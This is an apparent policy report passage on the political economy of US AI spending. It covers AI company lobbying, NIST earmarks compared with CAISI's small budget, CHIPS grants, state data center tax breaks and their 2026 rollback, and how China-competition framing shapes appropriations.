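The large technology companies still spend the most on lobbying, but the AI developers' spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million a year later, according to *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026). Over the same period, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, increased its spending from $123,000 to $420,000. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta was still the biggest spender in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million.

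Lobbying totals can differ depending on who compiles them. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.5 million. One possible cause is double counting. A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same money as income. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI reported $1.02 million and paid four firms another $330,000 by the Revolving Door Project's count. If OpenAI followed the rule, its $1.02 million already includes the $330,000.

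*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, uses a wider count that includes many more organizations. It lists 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. Many lobbied for several clients, and corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of the lobbyist–client pairs. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, 91. The count includes any lobbyist with even one mention of AI in a filing, so it shows how widespread the subject has become but is a poor measure of lobbying effort.

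Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million in 2025 from work whose filings mentioned AI. Some of that money came from opponents of the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid its lobbyists more than $1 million.

### What the filings ask for

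Lobbying filings list subjects but usually leave out what the company wanted. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), covering the end of 2025, lists its specific issues as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright." The form doesn't show whether OpenAI's lobbyists mentioned CAISI's budget.

Anthropic's filings are more detailed. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) lists export controls, energy infrastructure, permitting, defense purchasing and about a dozen other matters. Under the 2027 federal budget, it names the Census Bureau, the Food and Drug Administration, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. It does not name NIST or CAISI there, though the phrase "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" could cover a conversation about either. The clearest budget request for AI in the filing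 is therefore for the Genesis Mission, a capability program.

Most of the subjects in these filings concern rules, such as whether companies can export a chip, train on copyrighted books or connect a data center to the grid. AMD, which reported lobbying on how the government carried out the CHIPS Act, is one of the few companies with an obvious interest in a subsidy. Using total AI lobbying to explain budget decisions therefore overstates how much companies lobby over budgets.

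### Whether companies lobby for safety money

Some AI companies do lobby for federal work on AI standards and testing. In a policy memo written while Congress was considering the 2024 budget, Anthropic recommended giving NIST $15 million more for its AI work than in 2023. In 2025 it was the only frontier developer among the 24 signers of a letter asking Senate appropriators for an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). A few weeks later, Anthropic (2025) told a House committee that Congress should authorize CAISI permanently. It also lobbied on "National Institute of Standards and Technology matters" between July and September, according to Legis1.

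This support has been uneven. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent House appropriators a similar letter in April 2026, but neither Anthropic nor any other frontier developer signed it. The 26 signers included the software company Workday and a software trade association. This letter asked for an increase without naming a sum, which gives appropriators less guidance.

OpenAI also wants more money for CAISI. Lehane's letter called for "fully resourcing the CAISI" and hiring experts on frontier models. In the same passage, it proposed protecting companies that work with CAISI from state laws on the safety of frontier models. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pressed Congress to fund more testing at the Commerce Department but opposed requiring government approval before models are released (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*,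 2026).

These requests fit Olson's exception for a member with an unusually large share of the gain. A well-funded CAISI gives a developer one federal office to deal with and an argument against fifty sets of state rules. Altman's position also fits Wilson's table, because it would keep testing in the cell where developers bear no cost. The money is just as useful when the companies requesting it are self-interested, and a safety advocate can reasonably accept their help. But the companies are asking for testing that they take part in, and none of these requests includes grants for independent safety research at universities, which would benefit any one developer much less.

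The effort is also small compared with the rest of their lobbying. Lehane devoted one bullet point of an eleven-page letter to CAISI's resources and several pages to energy and manufacturing. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*, said the two developers are exposed to different risks and lobby to reduce them, with Anthropic concentrating on export controls and safety standards and OpenAI on copyright, energy and infrastructure.

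### Whether lobbying money buys outcomes

Tanglis and O'Grady wrote that the surge in AI lobbyists had "effectively throttled federal regulation". They counted lobbyists carefully but did not test that claim. The newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* observed that recent policy changes matched the interests of the biggest spenders. Nvidia is the best example. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, Nvidia increased its lobbying budget from about $640,000 to $4.9 million, the administration approved sales of its AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from a defense bill.

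Higher lobbying spending does not always bring favorable policy. Anthropic outspent Nvidia on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, yet in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic's models offline. Companies also lobby more when they are in trouble in Washington, so spending can correlate with outcomes, positively or negatively, without causing them.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors, is the broadest attempt to measure lobbying's effect on policy. They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what issue each had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. For each issue, they added up each side's resources, such as lobbying budgets, campaign donations and former officials on the payroll. The side with more resources was only slightly more likely to get its way, and existing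 policy usually survived no matter who wanted to change it.

Baumgartner and his colleagues offered two reasons. The first is that well-funded organizations often oppose each other, so their money partly cancels out. AI policy already has fights like this. Munis (2026) reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing liability bills in Illinois. The second is that existing policy reflects earlier contests, which richer groups may have won. A study of attempted changes will miss that advantage.

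The finding seriously weakens the claim that the size of the AI lobby is enough to explain what legislatures fund. It applies less well to chip subsidies, because almost all the organized money there was on one side, and only about one in six of the 98 issues had a single side. The method also leaves out subjects that nobody lobbied on, and Olson's theory is largely about those.

Studies of narrower benefits find larger effects. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), by John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman, compares universities' lobbying budgets with the earmarks they received. Universities with a home-state senator on the Senate Appropriations Committee got $11 to $17 in earmarks for each dollar of lobbying, and those with a local member on the House committee got $20 to $36. For universities with neither, the return was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

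The two sets of results can be reconciled. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) examined energy bills in Congress and estimated that lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing very little, but that the average return was still above 130 percent because the bills were worth so much to the companies. Similarly, the one percentage point in the chipmaker example could be far too high without changing the conclusion. If lobbying raised the chance of a $5 billion award by only a tenth of a point, it would still be worth $5 million, roughly Nvidia's enlarged lobbying budget.

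Access to the right legislator seems to matter more than the size of the lobbying budget. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Companies hire lobbyists with such connections. One of the lobbyists Anthropic added in early 2026 had been legislative director to Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee.

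CAISI's funding resembles an earmark in some ways: it is small, few people notice it, and no industry opposes it. Lobbying for it might therefore be well worth the effort if an appropriator has a reason to care. Senator Chris Van Hollen might have one, because NIST has its headquarters in his state, Maryland. He was the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds NIST when the 2025 letter went out. But CAISI provides only a few dozen jobs in one suburb, which gives a senator much less to defend than a chip factory does.

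## Following the jobs: fabs, data centers and district projects

A senator who brings a chip factory, or fab, to the state can point to it when seeking reelection. Legislators try to persuade voters that they personally made something good happen, so that voters will keep them in office to do it again. The political scientist David Mayhew called this credit claiming in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). The claim is easiest to believe when the benefit is in one place. A member of Congress can plausibly take credit for a laboratory in the district, but hardly for a growing economy or a disaster that didn't happen.

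### What one district pays

Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, modeled what happens when legislators care only about their own districts. In their model, n districts share the tax bill equally. A project gives its home district a benefit b and costs the country c, so the district pays c/n. Its legislator favors the project whenever b is greater than c/n, although the country gains only if b is greater than c.

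Suppose a research building costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to its district. If all 435 House districts split the cost evenly, the home district pays $0.23 million and gains $59.8 million on net, while the country loses $40 million. If every district gets such a building, each one pays $100 million for something worth $60 million. Even then, no member has a reason to give up the local building, because doing so would save the district only $0.23 million and lose it $60 million in value.

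The model assumes that legislators let each other decide about projects at home, a norm called universalism. It predicts that legislatures with more districts spend more, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and Malhotra (2007) reviewed the tests in *The Law of k/n*. American city councils with 1 percent more seats spend 0.11 to 0.32 percent more per resident, and larger state senates also spend more. Larger state lower houses don't, and in one study they spend less. Chen and Malhotra argue that this is because several lower-house districts lie inside each senate district, so representatives have to share a project's benefits with their neighbors. *Spatially Targeted Government Spending and Heterogeneous Constituent Cost Shares* (2009) raises a more basic doubt, because people who like government spending may also like having more elected officials.

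The model does not explain the neglect of safety, however well it explains overspending. Suppose a safety program costs $100 million and is worth $1 billion to the country, with costs and benefits spread evenly across the 435 House districts. Each district would gain $2.3 million and pay $230,000, so under the model every member should vote for it.

This calculation leaves out, among other things, legislators' limited time. Chen and Malhotra's version of the model includes a cost of proposing a bill, because a member who pushes one measure has less time and staff for others. A member who can push only one item this year gains $59.8 million for the district by choosing the building and $2.1 million by choosing the safety program. The district also gets that $2.1 million if another member sponsors the program. The model therefore predicts that the program will have trouble finding a sponsor,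 even though it would get 435 votes.

### Whether voters notice

In the model, a dollar of benefit is also worth the same to a legislator whether or not anyone sees it. R. Douglas Arnold dropped that assumption in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). He argued that voters reward a legislator only if they notice an effect, trace it to a government action, and trace that action to their own representative. People notice effects that are large, come soon and happen near them. It also helps if someone, such as a challenger or an activist, points the effect out.

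We can roughly add this to the model by multiplying each benefit by the share of it that voters notice and by the chance that they credit their own member. If voters notice half the value of the research building and have a one-in-five chance of crediting the member, its $60 million counts as $6 million. If they notice 5 percent of the safety program's value and have a one-in-a-hundred chance of crediting the member, its $2.3 million counts as $1,150. These shares are invented, but almost any plausible ones give a similar result, because a successful safety program leaves voters nothing to notice.

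Research on how legislators and voters behave supports the theory less well than its popularity suggests. Legislators do seem to act as Arnold expected. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, a study of seven state legislatures, found that members brought home less state money once term limits kept them from running again, as one would expect if they had been doing it for votes. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* found in survey experiments that political elites responded to how easily voters could link a policy to its effects, but prospective voters did not.

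But claiming credit may not win votes. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 years of social media posts and newsletters from members of Congress with surveys of their constituents. In experiments, people thought better of a legislator whose claim they had just read. Outside the experiments, members who claimed more credit were no more popular, probably because only 1 to 5 percent of constituents follow them or get the newsletter. Simas and colleagues suggest that the claims may be meant for others, such as interest groups, journalists and fellow politicians. Those who benefit directly from the funding, such as university presidents and building contractors, also know which legislator secured it.

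Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* compares two New Deal job programs. The Works Progress Administration, which hired people directly, won votes for the Democrats who had created it, while the Public Works Administration, which subsidized private employers, had no detectable effect on voting. Chip grants and data center tax breaks resemble the second program because Intel or Amazon pays the workers. Legislators may therefore be overestimating how many votes these jobs win them, but what they believe affects the budget more than whether they are right.

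### The earmarks in NIST's budget

Congress gave NIST no earmarks in fiscal 2025, when the agency operated under a continuing resolution. For fiscal 2026, Gates and Szakal list $405.3 million in earmarks in NIST's research and services account and $257.9 million in its construction account. The total of $663.2 million is 36 percent of NIST's budget and at least 66 times CAISI's share, which Congress capped at $10 million.

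NIST passes most of this money on to other institutions. The construction earmarks help pay for a bioscience center at the University of Louisville, a cancer center at the University of Kansas, a health science complex at the University of Maine and a "bio-design" hub at an art college in Baltimore. The research earmarks go to universities and laboratories for work in fields including advanced manufacturing, reactor operations and AI. The 66 to 1 ratio compares what Congress will spend on named local projects with what it will spend on a national testing program in the same agency. It is not a ratio of capability to safety spending, because a few of the earmarks count as capability spending but many have nothing to do with AI.

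Nine of the better-known construction projects are in Kansas, Kentucky, Maine, Maryland, New Hampshire and Washington. All six states had a senator on the Appropriations Committee when the bill passed. Susan Collins of Maine chaired the committee, and Jerry Moran of Kansas chaired the subcommittee that funds NIST. More than half of all states have a senator on the committee, so nine projects are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit de Figueiredo and Silverman's finding that lobbying paid off for universities represented by an appropriator.

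An earmark also solves Arnold's tracing problem. Congress has published members' requests since 2021, so anyone can see both the building and the name of the member who asked for it. By contrast, the committee text lists "up to" $10 million for CAISI without a member's name beside it.

It is unclear whether earmarks take money from NIST's laboratories. They could help the agency by giving dozens of members a reason to vote for the bill that funds it. Excluding earmarks, though, NIST's budget grew only from $1,157.0 million to $1,183.9 million in 2026, and the increase went to maintaining its buildings.

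The House committee's bill for 2027 looks more like a direct trade of laboratory funding for earmarks. It gives the research and services account exactly $1 billion, of which $274.6 million is for earmarks and $725.4 million is for NIST's own laboratories. The laboratory figure is $3.8 million below the president's request, even though the House rejected most of the president's cuts elsewhere in the agency. The round total suggests that appropriators settled on $1 billion and then divided it, in which case every dollar of earmarks left a dollar less for the laboratories. The $17 million increase requested for CAISI equals about 6 percent of those earmarks.

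### The map of chip awards

The four largest awards under the CHIPS and Science Act, worth about $25 billion in total, support plants in seven states: Intel's in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon; TSMC's in Arizona; Micron's in New York and Idaho; and Samsung's in Texas. Those states have 14 senators, so at least 50 of the 64 senators who voted for the act represented states that got none of this money.

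Some of those 50 may have hoped for a plant, because the Commerce Department chose the recipients after the vote, and smaller awards reached other states. Still, if local jobs alone explained the vote, we would expect the program to have given most states something. Local jobs explain the support of the act's most committed backers much better than they explain its majority.

TSMC expected its Arizona plants to create about 6,000 permanent jobs, which comes to about $1.1 million in grants per job, before counting the tax credit.

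Congress has a long record with projects of this kind. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied six federal attempts to develop commercial technology: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. They judged most of them economic failures, with satellites the clearest exception, and attributed much of the trouble to how a program's politics change as it grows. Early research spends little in any one district, and few legislators care about it. Once the program starts building a large demonstration plant, contractors and workers depend on it, and their representatives defend it even after the economic case has collapsed. Cohen and Noll wrote that the synthetic fuels program "had a quality of madness to it." *New Technology Policy*, an article in *Regulation*, a magazine that opposes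 such subsidies, puts the waste in that program at $3 billion.

Local jobs delayed the end of these programs, but Congress still stopped funding the airliner in 1971 and the breeder reactor in 1983. Safety testing has no equivalent protection because it never reaches a construction stage. An office that evaluates models can do its work well for decades and still look like early research to an appropriator.

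### State tax exemptions for data centers

States compete for data centers mainly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. The servers cost far more than the building and need replacing about every five years, so the exemption keeps saving operators money after construction ends.

| State | Revenue given up in a recent year | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.6 billion | About $100 million a year, as first projected |
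| Texas | Over $1 billion | $130 million, as first estimated |
| Georgia | $625 million | $10 million, actual cost in 2020 |
| Illinois | $370 million | $10 million, early in the program |

The national total is uncertain. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report for the watchdog group Good Jobs First, identified ten states that each lose more than $100 million a year to data center tax breaks. Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025) puts their combined loss at about $3.1 billion, or 310 times CAISI's maximum. That figure predates the latest increases, and Good Jobs First has since counted 14 states that disclose nothing, according to News From The States. The group also puts Georgia's loss at $1 billion or more, well above the figure in the table.

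Legislatures don't vote on the size of these tax benefits, which grow with companies' purchases. In Virginia, data center operators bought $21.7 billion of tax-exempt equipment in fiscal 2024 and $33.2 billion in fiscal 2025, so the tax benefit rose by about half in a year.

Virginia has the best public data on data center jobs. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), credits the industry with 74,000 jobs across the state, mostly from construction. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Construction takes 12 to 18 months, and about 1,500 people work on the site at its height. This timing is convenient for politicians because a project approved early in a two-year term can have its largest workforce around election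 day.

The cost per job depends on which jobs one counts. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), operators saved $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. This figure is higher than the $1.6 billion in the table above, probably because it includes the local share of the sales tax.

| Jobs counted, fiscal 2025 | Number | Tax benefit per job |
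|---|---|---|
| Added that year | 1,610 | $1.2 million |
| All direct jobs at data centers | 9,395 | $207,000 |
| Direct jobs plus others they support | 31,502 | $62,000 |

The $1.2 million figure, which opponents will prefer, is somewhat unfair because much of the exempt equipment went to existing data centers. The $207,000 figure is a better guide to what Virginia gives up each year for each permanent job. The operators reported the direct jobs and the tax savings, and no state agency checked those figures. The other 22,107 jobs in the last row are an estimate from the state economic development agency's model.

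Cobler (2026), in *Texas' multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*, reported that Texas had audited 20 of the 138 data centers with the tax break and found six out of compliance.

### Whether the exemptions pay for themselves

Tax revenue is also part of the case for the exemption. The Virginia Department of Taxation estimates that the investments of 2024 and 2025 will bring in $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.23 billion given up. Local governments get two-thirds of that revenue, mostly from property taxes. JLARC found that the industry supplied between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with mature data center markets. A county board at the top of that range has a strong reason to want more data centers, even if they employ very few people.

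That comparison counts all the revenue, including what would have come in without the exemption. To estimate the exemption's own effect, the department makes a second calculation, which assumes that 90 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere without it, a figure from a 2019 JLARC review. On that assumption, Virginia and its localities would have been about $1.3 billion worse off without the exemption. The result depends heavily on the 90 percent figure. With the exemption, Virginia and its localities net $2.11 billion. Without it, they could have taxed the equipment too, and would have netted $8.58 billion if all the investment had still come, or proportionally less if only some had. The exemption breaks even if about 75 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere. Below that share, it loses money, even before counting the cost of any public services the data centers use.

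Even a p of 90 percent is bad for the country, since most of those data centers would have been built in another state. Most of Virginia's competitors have similar exemptions, so a good deal of this money pays companies to choose between states with much the same offer.

The National Taxpayers Union, which favors lower taxes, disputes the word "subsidy" and regards the exemptions as ordinary tax treatment. It has a respectable argument, since a sales tax is supposed to fall on consumers, and taxing business equipment as well taxes the same product twice. The argument would be more convincing if states exempted every business's equipment. Virginia reserves this exemption for operators that sign an agreement with the state, and they generally have to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). Whether or not they are subsidies, the exemptions are capability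 spending because they make computing cheaper.

### The reversal of 2026

In 2026 legislators began to see data centers as a liability. By March, more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). What they actually did was mostly modest:

- Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers and refurbished data centers but kept the rest (Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026)).
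- Arizona froze its exemption through 2029, as Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reported.
- Virginia's legislature adjourned without a budget because of a dispute over the exemption. It later adopted the country's first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use and left the exemption in place (Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).
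- In Pennsylvania both chambers passed repeal language in June, but it never reached the governor. The state is on course to give up nearly $2 billion by 2031, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026).

Critics of the exemption had enough support to hold up the budget in Virginia and won floor votes in Pennsylvania, but an existing tax break stays in place when legislators deadlock.

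Some governments went further and restricted construction. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium, a pause of up to a year on new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) noted that 14 state legislatures had considered restrictions, but that towns and counties had enacted most of those in force.

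In the November elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in 40 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centers outright, and four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. The 40-to-1 result also overstates national opposition, because measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

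Adding one term to the distributive model can explain this reversal. Let h be the harm a project does to its own district through noise, land use or higher electricity bills. The district now gains only if b is greater than c/n + h. Once construction ends, b shrinks to about 50 jobs and whatever property tax the county collects, while h continues. JLARC found in 2024 that data centers were then paying their full share of electricity costs, but projected that new demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs by 2040.

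Voters easily notice increases in their monthly bills, and many people pointed to data centers as the cause. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, called the incumbent "the face of data centers." The cost to taxpayers has also become too large to ignore. Virginia's exemption came to about $220 per resident in fiscal 2025, compared with three cents per American for CAISI.

### Whether the backlash moves money to safety research

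So far there is no sign that local opposition to data centers leads to more funding for AI safety. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists voters' reasons as energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. People could make most of these complaints about any large industrial site, such as an aluminum smelter. A town's ban on data centers doesn't affect the models that companies train elsewhere, and a zoning rule provides no money that could be redirected to safety.

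Repealing a data center tax exemption raises revenue, but there are already competing proposals for using it. Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) described the exemptions as a target for politicians who want to pay for income and property tax cuts. In Texas, Good Jobs First projects the exemption's cost at close to $3.3 billion. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reported that opponents there contrast the tax break with school closures. Schools and tax cuts are both visible and local, and no state is known to have put recovered revenue into AI safety research.

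Repealing the exemption may also free up less money for other spending than the headline figures imply. If Virginia is right that 90 percent of the investment depends on the exemption, repeal would have brought in about $323 million in sales tax over two years rather than $3.2 billion, because most of the purchases would have happened in other states.

The backlash could still narrow the gap between capability and safety by making capability more expensive. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reported that losing the exemptions could raise project costs by 7 percent or more. That would slow some construction, but it would not fund testing of dangerous models.

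The sums needed for safety are small by state standards. One percent of Virginia's fiscal 2025 exemption would be $19 million, nearly twice CAISI's maximum funding for 2026. But a state legislator who wants to respond to angry voters can instead back a moratorium on construction, which needs no appropriation, and voters can see that nothing is being built.

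## Checking how competition with China and national security shape requests

At least 50 of the 64 senators who voted for the 2022 chip subsidies represented states that got none of the four largest awards. The act's sponsors could still offer those senators an argument about China, because that argument doesn't depend on where the factories go.

### Why a rival is easier to budget for than a risk

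An appropriator who accepts a security argument can rely mostly on existing measures and institutions. Analysts can measure the gap with a named rival in chips produced or test scores, and the Pentagon and the armed services committees are already in place to act on the request. Congress also enacted a defense authorization bill every year from 1961 through 2025. The bill provides no money itself, but members attach other programs to it because they expect it to pass. The defense law of January 2021 created the chip grants and also the National AI Initiative, a mostly civilian research effort led by NSF.

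Supporters of AI spending can cite the measured gap between American and Chinese models whether it narrows or widens. If it narrows, they can argue that the United States has to spend more to stay ahead, and if it widens, that the spending is working and should continue.

Someone asking for money to prevent an AI disaster has no such measure. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year and a safety program halves it. The chance of ten years without one then rises from about 98 to 99 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe is almost as likely if the program fails as if it works. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the program is worth $10 billion a year, but no oversight committee could confirm that from experience.

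In principle, defense spending is also hard to justify by its results, because nobody can observe a war that deterrence prevented. The Pentagon instead compares its forces with a rival's. Supporters of AI safety can't make a similar comparison unless they also invoke a rival, such as China.

### The commission's $32 billion and what followed

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study AI as a security issue. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) describes the commission's 750-page final report, which urged Congress to double spending on nondefense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Schmidt and Work expected the country to need "hundreds of billions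 in federal spending in the coming years".

NSCAI's *Winning the Technology Competition* also proposed a new agency, a National Technology Foundation, to "more aggressively move science into engineering". Congress never created the agency, whose budget was to reach $20 billion by 2026, more than twice what NSF now gets.

| Request in 2021 | Target | What followed | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
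| Nondefense AI research, fiscal 2025 | $16 billion | About $3.3 billion | 21% |
| Nondefense AI research, fiscal 2026 | $32 billion | About $2.2 billion requested | 7% |
| Domestic chip manufacturing | "Perhaps $35 billion" | $39 billion in factory grants | 111% |

The 2025 figures come from *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Its $3.3 billion matches the president's request for that year, so actual spending may differ. The 2026 request probably understates spending, but even $3.3 billion would be only about 10 percent of the target. On the commission's doubling schedule, research funding should have passed $3.3 billion in 2023.

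The commission's military target was $8 billion a year by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion. Nobody can say with confidence whether the Pentagon met it. The official research tables list $636 million for 2026, less than half the commission's starting figure, so the two counts can't cover the same activities. The Pentagon's $13.4 billion for autonomous systems would easily exceed the target, but only because it includes whole aircraft and boats.

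The commission cited competition with China in asking for money for both research and chip factories. Congress gave the factories the full amount requested but gave research only a small fraction. Citing China evidently wasn't enough to win an appropriation, though it may have helped a program that large companies already supported.

Funding came closer to meeting a smaller target. The National AI Initiative Act set a target of $93 million for NIST's AI work by fiscal 2025. According to Peterson, that work was to include standards and reducing risks to safety, privacy and security. NIST's AI program received $51 million that year, 55 percent of the target. The shortfall was $42 million, compared with a shortfall of nearly $13 billion for the commission's research goal.

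### From leadership to dominance

Schmidt and Work wanted the United States to remain a leader in AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and the Department of Commerce notes that the plan names NIST in many of its recommended actions. The plan also recommended safety research on interpretability and on methods for controlling AI systems, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF. It argued for this partly because the military can't easily rely on models whose workings nobody understands.

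By 2026, "dominance" had become a standard word in budget documents. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the source of the official AI research totals, states that the purpose of federal AI research is to complement industry and "help achieve U.S. global dominance in AI". When the House Science Committee met in July to examine the 2027 research budget, it set out three key questions, none of them about risks from AI. One was how the budget would affect national security and "global dominance of emerging technologies".

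Appropriators use similar language. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce, Justice and science bill by 32 votes to 28. The committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) puts AI under the heading "Counters China and maintains America's competitive edge". This broad heading also covers quantum technology, the return of astronauts to the Moon and the fight against fentanyl. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* justifies funding NSF and NIST as a way to keep the country "at the forefront" of AI and other fields.

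Neither committee mentioned AI safety or CAISI in its summary. Press summaries are short and partisan, and would seldom mention an office as small as CAISI. But these summaries are still useful evidence of which reasons members expect other people to accept.

### How NIST justifies CAISI's increase

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* is the clearest example of safety work recast in terms of international competition. Its description of the program that includes CAISI opens by saying that the country is "in a battle for global leadership" in critical technologies. It says the extra $16 million for CAISI would speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and strengthen "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

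The request then lists CAISI's tasks, which are to test commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, analyze leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and track AI progress at home and abroad. Most people who work on catastrophic risk would call the first task safety testing. But the four pages that describe the program and justify the increase use the word "safety" only once, in a promise about NIST's own workplace.

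The $16 million would pay for 34 new positions, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two "senior cyber offense" specialists. No job title refers to interpretability or to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Titles are only a rough guide, though, because a research scientist could work on either.

NIST proposes to judge the increase by a single measure, the number of published testing reports on frontier models.

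| Published reports on frontier models | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Without the increase | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Taken literally, this means the first year's increase buys four reports at $4 million each, although the staff would also do other work. Appropriators can easily check a count of reports, but not a count of avoided disasters. However, a report that changes nothing counts as much as any other. Counting reports also favors testing Chinese models, because many of them are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Testing an unreleased American model requires the company's agreement and probably a negotiation over what the government may publish.

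Gates and Szakal used almost the same wording about dominance when they briefed NIST's advisers in June, so it wasn't only for Congress.

### Three names and a narrower mandate

The first renaming of the AI Safety Institute nearly kept the word "safety". On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the change was days away and that a draft press release left the office's duties largely the same. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reported that Lutnick complained officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

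Reactions at the time differed in emphasis. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) stressed the new attention to commercial AI's potential. FedScoop wrote that the main role was "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed a continuation of the institute's core mission. All three were responding to the announcement, before the office had done anything under its new name.

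On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This second renaming had nothing to do with testing policy. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term in December.

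The mandate matters more than either name. On the page NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also has to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas:

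- helping AI spread through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

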